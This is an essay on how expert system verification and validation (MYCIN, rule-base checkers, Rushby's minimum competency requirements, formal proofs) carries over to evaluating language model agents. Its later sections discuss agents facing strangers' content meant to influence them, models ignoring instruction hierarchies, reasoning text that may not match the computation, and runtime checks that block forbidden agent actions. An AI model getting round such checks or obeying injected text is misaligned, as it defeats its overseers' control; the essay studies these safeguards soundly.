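# Lessons from expert system validation for evaluating language model agents

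## Expert systems, language model agents, and the meaning of verification and validation

An expert system is a computer program that solves specialist problems by applying knowledge that people have written down, usually as if-then rules. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and companies adopted the technique in the 1980s. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) gives some typical examples. R1/XCON configured VAX computers for their maker, Digital; ExperTAX advised on corporate tax planning; and ONCOCIN helped doctors choose chemotherapy treatments. A wrong answer could cost a firm money or harm a patient, so a research field developed around checking these programs.

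A language model agent is a newer kind of program that combines a language model with tools, memory and instructions so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. People now give agents specialist work too and, like the builders of expert systems, face the question of what evidence would justify relying on the program.

### A consultation with MYCIN

A Stanford University team developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for patients with serious infections. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the system has two main parts. The rule base holds the medical knowledge, and the inference engine, a separate program, selects rules from it and applies them to the patient. One of the simpler rules is roughly that if the culture came from the throat and the organism is a streptococcus, then there is strong evidence (.8) that it does not belong to group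 D. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, counts 200 rules in 1975, and the total had reached almost 500 by 1978.

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a 1978 session about a real patient, a 34-year-old man whom Stanford physicians had already treated without MYCIN's help. The user reported a spinal fluid sample that showed no organisms under the microscope and whose culture was still pending. The user also reported neurological symptoms and abnormal signs observed by a physician. MYCIN classed the case as meningitis based on these answers. Because no bacterium had been identified, its rules had to rely on circumstances such as age, past surgery and blood count.

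In one MYCIN consultation, question 35 was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The user typed WHY instead of answering, and MYCIN printed the rule behind the question, RULE545. Five of its six conditions already held: the infection was meningitis, the stain showed no organisms, the infection was bacterial, the patient had no history of neurosurgery, and he was more than ten days old. If the sixth condition, that he had caught the infection in hospital, also held, the rule would count as evidence for several bacteria, including *E. coli* (.75) and *Klebsiella* (.5). The user then typed HOW to see why MYCIN had concluded that the infection was bacterial, and MYCIN listed seven rules with the strength of evidence from each.

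The user answered yes. The user also answered yes to a later question about serious burns, which triggered another rule that pointed to *Pseudomonas*. MYCIN then listed four bacteria that the treatment should cover, asked about allergies, kidney function and weight, and recommended ampicillin with gentamicin. It calculated the doses from the patient's weight of 70 kilograms and added a warning not to mix the two drugs in one bottle. The session took 43 questions.

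The decimals are certainty factors, numbers from −1 to +1 that express how strongly a rule's conditions support or undermine its conclusion. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the MYCIN team's book on the project, gives the nearest equivalent in probability for a hypothesis h and supporting evidence e:

CF ≈ (P(h given e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

The factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a physician thought *E. coli* 20% likely before seeing the evidence and 80% likely afterwards, the factor would be .6/.8, or .75. MYCIN also scaled a rule's factor by the certainty of its conditions, which is why RULE545's .75 for *E. coli* appears in the session's record as .74. The team conceded that the numbers were not really probabilities, because they also reflected the experts' views of how dangerous it would be to leave an organism untreated.

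### How the engine picks its rules

Nobody wrote out the order of those 43 questions in advance. Most of it came from backward chaining, in which the engine starts from a goal and works back to the facts that would establish it. MYCIN's top rule is, in effect, that if some organism requires therapy, the program should find the best drugs against it. As Shortliffe traces the process, the engine has no value yet for "some organism requires therapy", so it collects every rule that could supply one. Those rules have conditions of their own, such as whether the organism is significant, so the engine collects the rules for these too. Eventually it reaches a fact that no rule can supply, such as the site of a culture, and prompts the user for it. For laboratory results, the engine prompts the user first and tries rules only if the user does not have the answer.

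Forward chaining works in the opposite direction, from the known data to conclusions. The engine applies a rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusion to the data, and looks for another rule that applies. MYCIN had a few rules of this type. As soon as the user entered that a patient was male, one of them recorded that the patient was not pregnant, so MYCIN did not ask the physician about pregnancy.

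Often several rules apply at once, and the engine needs a way to choose. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, list five criteria that designers had proposed: a fixed ranking of the rules, a ranking of the data they match, a preference for the most specific rule, a network of precedence between rules, and a preference for whatever is most recent. Real engines combined these criteria. Forgy (1981), in *OPS5 User's Manual*, describes the standard strategy in OPS5, a programming language for rule-based systems. The engine first discards any rule that has already run on the same data. It then picks the rule that matches the newest data, and breaks ties by picking the rule with the most tests in its conditions. If rules are still tied, it picks one arbitrarily.

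MYCIN's engine generally ran every rule relevant to the current question, rather than choosing among them, and combined the evidence, because in medicine it is important to consider every possibility. The order of the rules could change the order of MYCIN's questions to the user, but it had little effect on the advice.

### Interview, prototype, revise

MYCIN's rules came from conversations with medical experts. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that asking the experts for everything they knew was useless, since they were not used to dissecting their own reasoning. The team succeeded by discussing particular difficult patients and pressing the experts to justify each question and decision. Each justification yielded a small piece of knowledge that the team could write as a rule and the experts could read back and criticise. Shortliffe, then a medical student, quickly had a prototype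 running that showed the experts what followed from the rules they had stated at each meeting.

After that, the work followed a six-step loop described in *Knowledge Engineering*. The expert tells the knowledge engineer, the person who turns expertise into rules, what to add or change. The engineer edits the rule base and reruns old cases to check that they still work. If any fail, the two discuss the problem and start again. Otherwise, the expert tries new cases until a problem turns up, and then they also start again. They stop after a "substantial number" of cases without trouble, though the chapter gives no figure. The team's testing was careful for its time, with a library of test cases that ran overnight and recorded every change in the advice.

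Building expert systems through prototypes suited projects with unclear requirements. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* describes a typical project as starting with users who cannot say what they really want and experts who cannot say what they really know. The requirements had to emerge from the prototypes, and many teams never wrote them down. Without written requirements, evaluators had little to check a system against.

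### Building it right, and building the right thing

Preece takes the standard explanation of verification and validation from the software engineer Barry Boehm: verification is "building the system right", and validation is "building the right system". (O'Keefe and O'Leary credit the same wording to a 1987 paper by O'Keefe and colleagues.) Verification compares the program with its specification and looks for internal defects, such as two rules that contradict each other. Validation checks whether the program does what its users need in the setting where they work. A program can pass verification and still fail validation if its specification omits or misstates something the users need.

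MYCIN comes close to a real example. The team's grant application of October 1973 described what the program should do, though it was not a formal specification. The program should advise physicians on antimicrobial drugs, using laboratory data and the physician's own observations, and explain its reasoning. The 1978 typescript shows a program doing both, and specialists rated its advice well. Yet MYCIN never ran on the hospital wards, where the team had originally meant to test it. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, a consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions, few physicians wanted to type that many answers, and some of the information was already stored on other computers in the same building. A doctor could get advice faster by telephoning a specialist. The team retired the infectious disease rule base in 1978.

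O'Keefe and O'Leary would class the typing as "assessment" and reserve "validation" for the quality of the program's decisions. By Boehm's wording it is a validation failure, and this wider sense is more useful to anyone deciding whether to install a system. The narrower sense does bring out a different gap, because an expert system is both a piece of software and a model of somebody's knowledge, and the software can be flawless while the model is mistaken. A checker could confirm that RULE545 contradicts no other rule and that the engine applies it exactly as written, without establishing whether meningitis caught in hospital points to *E. coli* as strongly as .75.

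### What a language model agent is

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have billions of them. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An optimisation procedure then shifts the weights slightly so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text, then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks where an automatic score or a human rating rewards success. No one writes a rule about meningitis at any stage, so the model's ability to handle a case comes from its weights and the text it is given.

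To make an agent, developers wrap the model in an ordinary program. That program sends the model a text containing standing instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, such as a search engine, a database or a command line. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit. The agent's environment is everything its tools can read or change, such as files, websites and other people's inboxes.

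Suppose a hospital gave an agent the case of the 34-year-old man, with access to his records and a drug reference. The agent might fetch the laboratory results, search the reference for drugs that reach the spinal fluid, check for allergies and write a paragraph of advice. On a second run it might check for allergies first, or not at all.

Runs differ because the program normally draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. The model gives every candidate token i a score zᵢ, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how far the draw favours the high scores:

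P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a low temperature, the program nearly always picks the top-scoring token, and at zero it always does. Even then, two runs can differ, because servers process many requests together and the grouping slightly affects rounding. Small chances of a difference also add up over a long task. If an agent had a 95% chance of repeating its previous action at each of 20 steps, the two runs would match completely only about 36% of the time.

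### The two side by side

An expert system stores its knowledge in a rule base, separate from the engine that uses it. The separation was never perfect, however. MYCIN's builders could not express the final choice of drugs entirely in rules and left part of it as ordinary program code. In a language model agent, most of the knowledge is spread through the weights, mixed with the ability to read, write and plan. The exceptions are the instructions and tool descriptions, which people write down.

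People can read a rule base, so a physician with no training in programming could look at RULE545 and object to it. Reading became harder as the rules grew in number and began to depend on one another, and Davis and King admit that some of MYCIN's rules had become opaque because the builders had added conditions only to stop the program from asking odd questions. Even so, the rules people read were the rules the program ran. An agent's weights are readable only as numbers. Researchers can recover some of what particular parts of a network compute, but nothing like a full list of its rules. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and though this text is often informative, it need not match the calculation that produced the answer.

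Given the same rules and answers, MYCIN would normally print the same advice. Other older systems were less consistent. OPS5 breaks some ties arbitrarily, with no guarantee of the same choice each time, and programs that do several things at once can behave differently from run to run. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, describe Remote Agent, the software that NASA put in control of its Deep Space One probe. It froze in flight because of a rare timing pattern between two of its processes that had never occurred in a year of extensive testing. For expert systems, such variation was mostly a minor problem in unusual cases, but developers of language model agents have to expect it in ordinary use. An agent's environment may also have changed between runs.

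Expert systems and language model agents differ most in the inputs they can receive. MYCIN accepted answers to its own questions, which covered about 65 patient and laboratory attributes in 1975, and checked most of them against a list or type of expected values. The checks did not catch everything. The computer scientist John McCarthy once deliberately told MYCIN that a male patient's culture came from amniotic fluid, and the program accepted it. Even with these restricted inputs, MYCIN had many possible outputs. Its team estimated that choosing six organisms to treat from the 120 on its list allows on the order of a billion combinations. An agent has no list of expected inputs. It takes any request that a person can put into words, and then whatever its tools return, including web pages and emails by strangers who may want to influence what it does.

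## Logical checks on the rules

A rule base is text in a strict format, so a program can search it for mistakes without running any cases. Researchers call this static verification. The same program can check rules about chemotherapy or adhesive tape with very little information about either subject, because it looks for logical patterns that would be suspicious in any field.

*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, divides the verification of an expert system into two tasks, checking that the knowledge base is correct and checking that the program applies it correctly. Static checkers do part of the first task, on the assumption that the inference engine works correctly.

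### Four anomalies

Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, sort the suspicious patterns into four types of anomaly.

A rule is redundant if the system would always reach the same final conclusions without it. For example, the rule "if someone is a professor and has tenure, then they are faculty" is redundant if the system also has the rule "if someone is a professor, then they are faculty", because the second rule covers every case that the first one covers.

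A set of rules contains a conflict, which the paper calls ambivalence, if some possible input leads to conclusions that cannot all be true. The simplest example is a set that includes both "if the patient has a fever, admit them" and "if the patient has a fever, do not admit them".

Circularity is a loop in the reasoning. With the rules "if someone has a degree, then they are a graduate" and "if someone is a graduate, then they have a degree", an engine could go back and forth forever without establishing either fact. The rules are useful only if the user can supply one of the two facts directly.

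Deficiency means some possible input produces no conclusion. If the only rules are "if the size is small, then the cost is low" and "if the size is large, then the cost is high", the system can't draw a conclusion about the cost of a medium-sized item.

An anomaly is only a symptom, so someone has to work out the cause. The redundant rule about tenured professors might be a harmless leftover, or it might be redundant only because the other rule has lost a condition. Deleting the redundant rule would then make things worse. Loops do no harm if the engine can detect them, and some gaps are deliberate because the right response to those inputs is to do nothing.

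Checkers can find many more conflicts if the builders declare which facts can never be true together. The usual example is that no patient is both male and pregnant. Without that declaration, a checker can catch a rule base that concludes "male" and "not male", but not one that concludes "male" and "pregnant", because it has no information that the two conflict. Experts in the subject have to supply the declarations, and people often discover that one is missing only when they read the checker's first results.

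### From pairs of rules to chains of rules

The team behind ONCOCIN, the Stanford chemotherapy adviser, built the first known checker. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that found common errors automatically while the team was still adding rules. The program put the rules that set the same value in the same context into a table, with one row per rule and one column per condition, and compared every pair of rows. For n rules this takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 561,270 for 1,060 rules, which a computer can do quickly. To look for gaps, the program listed every combination of values in the table and checked whether some row covered it.

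Lockheed's CHECK program followed in 1985. According to *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, it looked for redundant, conflicting and subsumed rules (a subsumed rule is one that a more general rule already covers), unnecessary conditions, and circular chains. Preece and colleagues point out that CHECK reported two rules as conflicting only if their conditions were identical, so it would miss the conflict between "if p and q then r" and "if q then not r".

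A more careful comparison would catch that pair, but no comparison of pairs is enough. Consider three rules:

- if p then q
- if q then r
- if p and s then not r

No two of these rules have the same conditions. The second and third have opposite conclusions, but their conditions look unrelated, since the second depends on q and the third on p and s. The contradiction appears only when someone follows the chain of rules. If the user enters p and s, the first rule gives q, the second then gives r, and the third gives not r.

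Allen Ginsberg's KB-Reducer, which he developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, follows such chains by tracing each conclusion back to the inputs that produce it. The program starts with rules that depend only on inputs and works upwards. In the example, q requires the input p, so r, which requires q, depends only on p. The conclusion "not r" requires p and s. The program then compares the two sets of inputs. Because {p} is contained in {p, s}, any case that yields "not r" must also yield r, and KB-Reducer reports a contradiction. If r had required only p and "not r" only s, a user could still have entered both inputs, so the program would have reported a potential contradiction unless the builders had declared that p and s never occur together.

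EVA, a larger Lockheed project that ran from 1986 to 1993, worked in the opposite direction. It started from a forbidden combination, such as male and pregnant, and reasoned backwards to find inputs that would prove it. The published papers on EVA report tests only on toy examples, so it is hard to know how well it would have worked on a large rule base.

Following chains of rules can take a great deal of computation. Twenty yes/no inputs have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and each further input doubles the total. KB-Reducer's worst case grows faster because a set of inputs can contain a fact, its opposite or neither, so 20 inputs give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sets.

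Ginsberg argued that real rule bases would rarely come near the worst case, since their builders would have to write rules that distinguish between all those combinations. The evidence mostly supports this. KB-Reducer took ten hours of processor time to check a base of 570 rules, and generated 35,000 sets of inputs. Preece reports in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that Boeing later ran a version on seven of its own systems and found various faults. None of the seven required the worst-case amount of computation, though the tool was still very computationally demanding.

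Gaps are harder to find than conflicts, because the checker has to consider combinations of inputs that no rule mentions. COVER was designed mainly to address this problem. Preece wrote the first version in Britain to check a medical system, then developed it with colleagues at Concordia University in Montreal, with funding from Bell Canada. COVER combines only inputs that existing rules already connect, and it starts with small combinations so that when it finds a gap, it can skip every larger combination that contains it. For a rule base with 144 rules and 49 inputs, each with three possible values, the ONCOCIN method would have needed 3⁴⁹ combinations, about 2.4 × 10²³. COVER generated about 11,000.

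The first shortcut can cause COVER to miss serious omissions. For example, if no rule in a medical system connects kidney function with the choice of drug, COVER may never report that such a rule is missing.

### What COVER found

Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, ran COVER on five expert systems that other people had built. Three were in everyday use and two were demonstrations. The developers had tested all five to their own satisfaction and delivered them to users. COVER still found errors, sometimes in large numbers.

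Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, later summarised the results for four of the five:

| System | Purpose | Size (rules or similar) | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR | Fault diagnosis for NASA | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TAPES | Choosing adhesive tapes | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| DISPLAN | Health care planning, UK Health Service | 405 | 40 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
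| DMS1 | Fault diagnosis for Bell Canada | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Preece's summary lists 5 redundancies and 40 conflicts for DISPLAN, but the two figures appear to be swapped, because the original table puts the conflicts in single figures. The summary also calls all these numbers anomalies, but they most likely include only the anomalies that exposed a real error. The original paper gives both counts, and it describes a harmless gap in DMS1, for which the summary shows no gaps.

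On that reading, COVER found 118 anomalies that pointed to real errors. DISPLAN had about 16 for every 100 rules, while DMS1 had fewer than 2. Preece and Shinghal suggest one reason is that DISPLAN was the only system that made heavy use of rules with variables, which apply to many things at once and are easier to get wrong.

The individual errors are more informative than the totals. MMU FDIR diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, the jet-powered backpack that let astronauts fly free of their spacecraft. One of its rules was meant to report that the automatic attitude hold had failed to correct a roll. The rule could never run because it required the hold to be off and the gyro to be on, a combination that the declarations ruled out. It should have required the hold to be on. A tester would have found the error only by simulating that failure and noticing that no message appeared.

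In DISPLAN, one rule set "going home" to "no" for a homeless patient. Another marked every category in the home assessment, including "going home", as "irrelevant" for homeless patients. The same patient therefore got two incompatible values, although each rule looks sensible when read alone. DISPLAN also had a redundant rule because the builders had introduced the idea of an irrelevant assessment without updating all the rules it affected. Checkers are especially useful during this kind of maintenance, since the people making the change may not remember every old rule it affects.

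The harmless gap that COVER reported in DMS1 was a missing rule for the case where no fuse had blown but the user had answered yes to a later question about replacing it. The engine would never ask about replacement after the user said no fuse had blown, so no rule was needed. Most of the false alarms came from gaps like this one, intentional loops, and overlapping rules that the engine resolved by their order.

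The fastest checks turned out to be the most useful. COVER first runs integrity checks, which look for conditions that nothing can satisfy, conclusions that nothing uses and inputs that no rule mentions. A misspelt word is enough to cause one of these anomalies. The checks' running time grows in proportion to the number of rules, and most of the anomalies they find are real errors. The search through chains took hours on DMS1. Across the five systems, its running time depended on how long and how branching the chains were, with no clear link to the number of rules. Most chains were short, which made the full search practical.

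Preece and Shinghal acknowledge that five systems are a small sample, and they did not compare COVER with ordinary testing on the same errors. But the result shows that developers who believe they have finished testing a rule base should still run a static checker.

### Consistent, complete and wrong

A rule base can pass all four checks and still recommend a treatment that could kill someone. Suppose a medical system has two rules, "if the patient is allergic to penicillin, prescribe penicillin" and "if the patient is not allergic to penicillin, prescribe something else". Together they cover every patient, and they contain no contradiction, redundancy, or loop.

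An expert could prevent this by declaring that an allergy to penicillin and a prescription for penicillin must never occur together. A checker would then report the first rule. But each declaration catches only mistakes that somebody has already thought of, and a long enough list of declarations is a second medical knowledge base that may have errors of its own. Preece calls this a fundamental limitation of all such programs, which "have no access to semantic knowledge about the real world". When researchers planted known faults in rule bases, static tools also missed a large share of them.

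The checkers could not handle every rule base, either. COVER assumes rules without certainty factors, which excludes MYCIN, whose rules could deliberately support opposing conclusions. EVA offered a limited check for rules with certainty factors, which could report a system that rated the same risk as both high (80%) and low (90%). Programmers often used rules in languages such as OPS5 as steps in a procedure, so reading those rules as statements of logic gave only a rough idea of what the program would do.

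### Contradictions in an agent's instructions

People write rules for language model agents, even though the model's weights contain no rules that a checker could read. Developers put an agent's standing instructions in a system prompt, often paste company policies into it, and set permissions for the agent's tools. AI companies also publish long specifications of how their models should behave.

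Tool permissions are the closest to an old rule base, because they name definite actions and ordinary code enforces them. One permission might let an agent delete any file in a project folder while another forbids it to delete backups. The two conflict when someone saves a backup in that folder. A permission for a tool that no longer exists is a dead rule, like the one in MMU FDIR. The checks from the 1980s and 1990s apply here almost unchanged, and they are quick enough to run after every edit.

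Instructions in ordinary English can contain the same faults. A shop's agent might have three instructions: treat any customer who reports a failed delivery as eligible for a refund; pay eligible customers immediately, without asking a manager; and ask a manager before refunding any order over $500. If a customer reports the failed delivery of a $600 order, the instructions conflict, as in the earlier three-rule example. Someone comparing them two at a time could easily miss the conflict, especially if three departments wrote them.

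Finding such conflicts automatically is harder in English than in a rule language. COVER worked with a fixed list of inputs and values, and even EVA relied on users to declare which terms were synonyms. For the shop's policy, somebody has to decide whether "refund", "store credit" and "money back" mean the same thing. A language model can do this well enough to be useful, and developers can ask one to search a prompt for contradictions. But it may miss some and report others that don't exist, so a search that finds none doesn't guarantee that the prompt has none, whereas a full search by COVER's method would find every conflict that fitted its definitions.

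OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (2025) gives an example of contradictory instructions in a prompt for a health care scheduling assistant. The prompt forbids the assistant to book an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, but later tells it to give urgent cases the earliest slot that day without contacting the patient first. The guide warns that GPT-5 may spend effort trying to reconcile such instructions, and that contradictions can harm its performance more than that of other models. It suggests rewriting the instructions so that they no longer conflict, much as an expert system builder would have done.

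If nobody repairs the conflict in an expert system, an engineer can usually look up which rule the engine will apply. In an agent, the model chooses which instruction to follow, and its choice may differ on each run. Companies try to limit this by ranking instructions. OpenAI's published specification, for example, puts the company's own rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's above a user's. That does not help the scheduling assistant, since both of its instructions came from the same developer. Models also do not always follow the ranking. In *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark with 3,538 examples, the best open-weight model tested followed the higher-ranked instruction only 48% of the time when two conflicted. Newer models may well do better.

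In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in model specifications by testing the models' behaviour, without logically analysing the text. Starting from a list of more than 3,000 values, they generated over 300,000 requests that forced a model to favour one value over another. They gave these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

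That figure alone is weak evidence of contradictions, because the companies train their models differently and may want different behaviour. A comparison within one company is better evidence. The researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification and found that cases where all five broke it were 5 to 13 times as common among the high-disagreement requests. Some of these requests exposed conflicts between principles. For instance, a model should assume the user means well but must also withhold dangerous information, and a request can have both innocent and harmful uses.

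Unlike COVER, this method can find conflicts between principles too vague to write in logic, but it finds only the conflicts that its generated requests trigger. It also needs a judge to decide whether an answer broke the specification. Three language models served as judges, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Some of that disagreement probably comes from the judges' mistakes, and some from ambiguous wording in the specification.

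## Stating what a system must do and must never do

Logical checkers need no statement of what a system is for, so they would pass a rule base that prescribes penicillin to patients allergic to it. To catch that mistake, an evaluator needs a requirement to compare the system with, and expert systems generally had none. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, warned that failures could therefore go unnoticed, because users did not know the correct output. A wrong diagnosis might look reasonable until an autopsy or an engine teardown revealed the error.

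John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, accepted that nobody can fully specify expertise in advance. He proposed separating the requirements that people can state precisely from the ones they can't.

### Service, desired and minimum requirements

Service requirements cover everything that does not depend on expertise, such as input format, speed and the explanations the program must offer. Developers can write and test these as strictly as they would for any other software. A limit on the number of questions in a MYCIN consultation would be a service requirement. If the team had set the limit at, say, 15, the program would have failed to meet it long before anyone considered using MYCIN on the wards.

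Competency requirements cover the expertise itself. Rushby's example is a program that must diagnose a machine's faults "at the level of competence of factory experts". Rushby acknowledged that such a requirement might have to be this vague.

Rushby then divided competency requirements into two kinds. The desired competency requirement describes how well the system should perform, usually in comparison with human experts. The minimum competency requirement describes how badly it is allowed to perform, much like a safety specification. In *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1988), a workshop paper, he argues that for many systems the important question before deployment is "how badly can it fail?" rather than how well it works. A program that gives good advice 95% of the time might meet its desired requirement and still violate its minimum requirement by recommending a single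 fatal dose. In *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems with Formal Specifications*, Meseguer and Preece give two medical examples: a diagnostic system must not ignore a life-threatening cause just because it is unlikely, and a treatment system must not prescribe a dose that endangers the patient's life.

Rushby's main example is the Automated Air Load Planning System (AALPS), which SRI built to plan how an army division's tanks, helicopters and other equipment should fit into transport aircraft. The army would like a near-optimal plan, but an optimal load is hard to define, and it is even harder to establish that a given plan is one. The minimum requirement is much sharper. Some equipment leaves by parachute in flight, and heavy items shift around inside the aircraft before they drop, so the aircraft must stay in trim (balanced within set limits) at every stage of unloading.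 A second program can read the plan and calculate the centre of gravity at each stage:

centre of gravity = Σ mᵢxᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the mass of an item and xᵢ is its distance ahead of the balance point. Suppose a 60-tonne aircraft takes off in balance, carrying two 10-tonne vehicles, one 5 metres ahead of the balance point and one 5 metres behind it. The rear vehicle rolls to a ramp 10 metres behind the balance point, which moves the centre of gravity 0.6 metres behind that point. When the vehicle drops out, the centre of gravity shifts to 0.7 metres ahead. When the front vehicle then rolls to the ramp, the centre of gravity moves to 1.4 metres behind. If the limit is 1 metre either way, the plan is unsafe, and a check of the loaded aircraft on the ground would not have shown this.

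A minimum requirement is not enough, since a program that must never load an aircraft out of trim can comply by loading nothing. The program also needs a desired requirement. For a similar vehicle-loading program, Preece suggests requiring at least 90% of plans to be within 15% of the optimum, but this brings back the problem of defining the optimum.

Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, tried the approach on MMU FDIR, the prototype that diagnosed faults in the astronauts' jet backpack. They wrote four minimum requirements:

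- The system must detect every fault in a stated class.
- It must not report faults that do not exist.
- Recovery must leave the backpack in a working, or at least safe, state.
- The diagnosis itself must never make the backpack unsafe.

The program broke the first requirement. If a thruster was on when nobody had commanded any movement, the program went into an endless loop and never reported the fault. The fourth requirement exposed a questionable design. When one of the two control units failed, the program next tested that unit's backup mode. Rushby and Crow thought the backup had almost certainly failed too, and thrusters could misfire during the test with the astronaut attached, so they thought it safer to try the other unit first. A search for contradictions or gaps in the rules would not have found this problem, because the rules carried out the risky procedure consistently.

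### Using a simulator as an adversary

Desired competency is harder to test, but Rushby saw a way to test it when engineers have an accurate model of the machine, as they do for electrical circuits. Such a model calculates the symptoms a fault would cause, and diagnosis is the reverse problem. A program could in principle try every combination of faults until the calculated symptoms matched the real ones, but a circuit with 30 components, each either working or broken, has over a billion combinations. An expert system is useful because it is faster than this exhaustive search.

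Testers can still use the model to test the expert system, in a role that Rushby calls a model-based adversary. They inject a fault into the model, give the resulting symptoms to the expert system and compare its diagnosis with the injected fault. Each test needs only one forward calculation, and the right answer is known in advance, so a computer can run many tests and report an exact success rate.

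Rushby cites Pearce's comparison of two systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's power supply. The first had 110 handwritten rules and correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. The second had 75 rules, which a program had generated from a model of the power supply. It diagnosed all 14 and took half as long to develop. Fourteen failures are too few for a firm conclusion, and a simulator can produce only the faults its builders thought to include. In medicine, there was usually no model accurate enough to use, so evaluators had to compare systems with human experts.

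The method suits agents that repair software or run computer networks, because a tester can break a copy of a working system in a known way and ask the agent to find the fault. It is much less suitable for an agent that gives legal advice, because nobody has a simulator that calculates what a court will decide.

### Proving that a rule base is safe

A program that checks AALPS's plans can reject an unsafe plan, but it can't guarantee that AALPS will never produce another. A mathematical proof could provide that guarantee, and Rushby demonstrates the method on a toy expert system that packs groceries.

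Every bag must weigh less than 30 pounds, the weight at which it might break. A bag counts as full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium ones or 24 small ones. The heaviest large item weighs 4 pounds, and the heaviest medium and small items weigh 2 pounds each. Exhaustive testing is impossible because, with six products and up to 100 items, there are about 7.8 × 10⁷⁷ possible orders. The proof must instead show that the bags start out safe and that no rule can make a safe bag unsafe.

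Empty bags are safe. The rule for large items adds one only to a bag with at most five, so the bag can't exceed 24 pounds. The rule for medium items adds one only to a bag with at most eleven, so that bag can't exceed 24 pounds either. The rule for small items fails because a bag of 14 can weigh 28 pounds without counting as full, and the rule can then add another and bring it to 30. The shop needs stronger bags or a stricter rule for small items.

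The same argument works for any rule base. Let W stand for the facts the system currently holds, W₀ for the facts at the start, and I for the safety requirement. The proof must establish two things:

1. I(W₀) is true.
2. For every rule k, if I(W) is true and k can run, then I is still true after k has run.

To do this, someone has to write the requirement in logic, and the rule language needs an exact mathematical meaning. The second condition was a serious obstacle because, in languages such as OPS5, the result depends on how the engine chooses between competing rules, which is complicated to describe.

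Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) proposed a compromise called approximate semantics in *Formal verification of AI software*. As Rushby and Crow later applied it, it describes what each rule does but not how the engine chooses between rules, so anything proved this way holds whichever rule the engine picks. These proofs can establish some safety limits, but generally not that the system gives the right answer. Rushby and Whitehurst also identified two patterns for writing specifications. In constraint satisfaction, the output must meet stated conditions, as in AALPS. In model inversion, the system works back from observed behaviour to the faults that would explain it.

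Rushby and Crow's attempted proof for MMU FDIR failed. The rules that tested a backup mode and the rules that declared it sound could be ready to run at the same moment, and the program worked only because the testing rules came earlier in the file. With the order reversed, it declared a suspect side of the backpack sound without testing it. A proof that ignored the order therefore could not have succeeded. The documentation for CLIPS, the program's language, warned users not to rely on this kind of ordering. The failed proof was useful because it exposed the risk that a new version of CLIPS might break the program without anyone changing a rule.

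It is hard to say how often proof would have been worth the effort. In 2001, Preece found "no known data" on its effectiveness, even though one of the five studies he reviewed was Rushby and Crow's. Meseguer and Preece say that formal specifications took a lot of work to write, as did proofs in general-purpose specification languages, and that few of the languages designed for expert systems had well-developed proof techniques. An earlier survey by Preece lists four attempts, including SRI's, to adapt such techniques from other software. Only IBM's had succeeded on an industrial scale, and the others had handled only toy systems. The lack of data shows that hardly anyone had used proof on a real expert system, not that proof was ineffective.

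### Hard limits on what an agent does

A rule-by-rule proof cannot be applied to a language model, because the weights contain no rules. The check on AALPS's plans transfers much more easily, because the centre of gravity is the same whether an expert system, a language model or a person produced the plan.

For an agent, such a check fits naturally between the model and its tools. For example, *AgentSpec*, a 2025 rule language, lets developers write limits that ordinary software enforces while the agent runs.

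Much of the evidence on whether agents need these limits comes from τ-bench and its successors, in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes the second version, τ²-bench, in which some tasks require the agent to refuse a request and others require it to act, so an agent that refuses everything fails. To pass a task, the agent must leave the database in the correct final state and satisfy a set of written statements about the task.

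*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the benchmark's airline tasks, where the tools carry out any properly formatted command, even one the policy forbids. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without an error message. The researchers then added four checks that compared each proposed change with the database and blocked it if it broke a rule. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a larger repeat. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though that test was small and the researchers did not repeat it. Both models are now well behind the best, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current agents.

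One of the four checks, which tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, was right all 161 times it intervened and accounted for almost all of the improvement. Another was right only 5% of the time. If a check crashed, the command went through, which avoids blocking legitimate work but would be a poor choice for a safety-critical limit. The checks added little on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already rejected forbidden commands.

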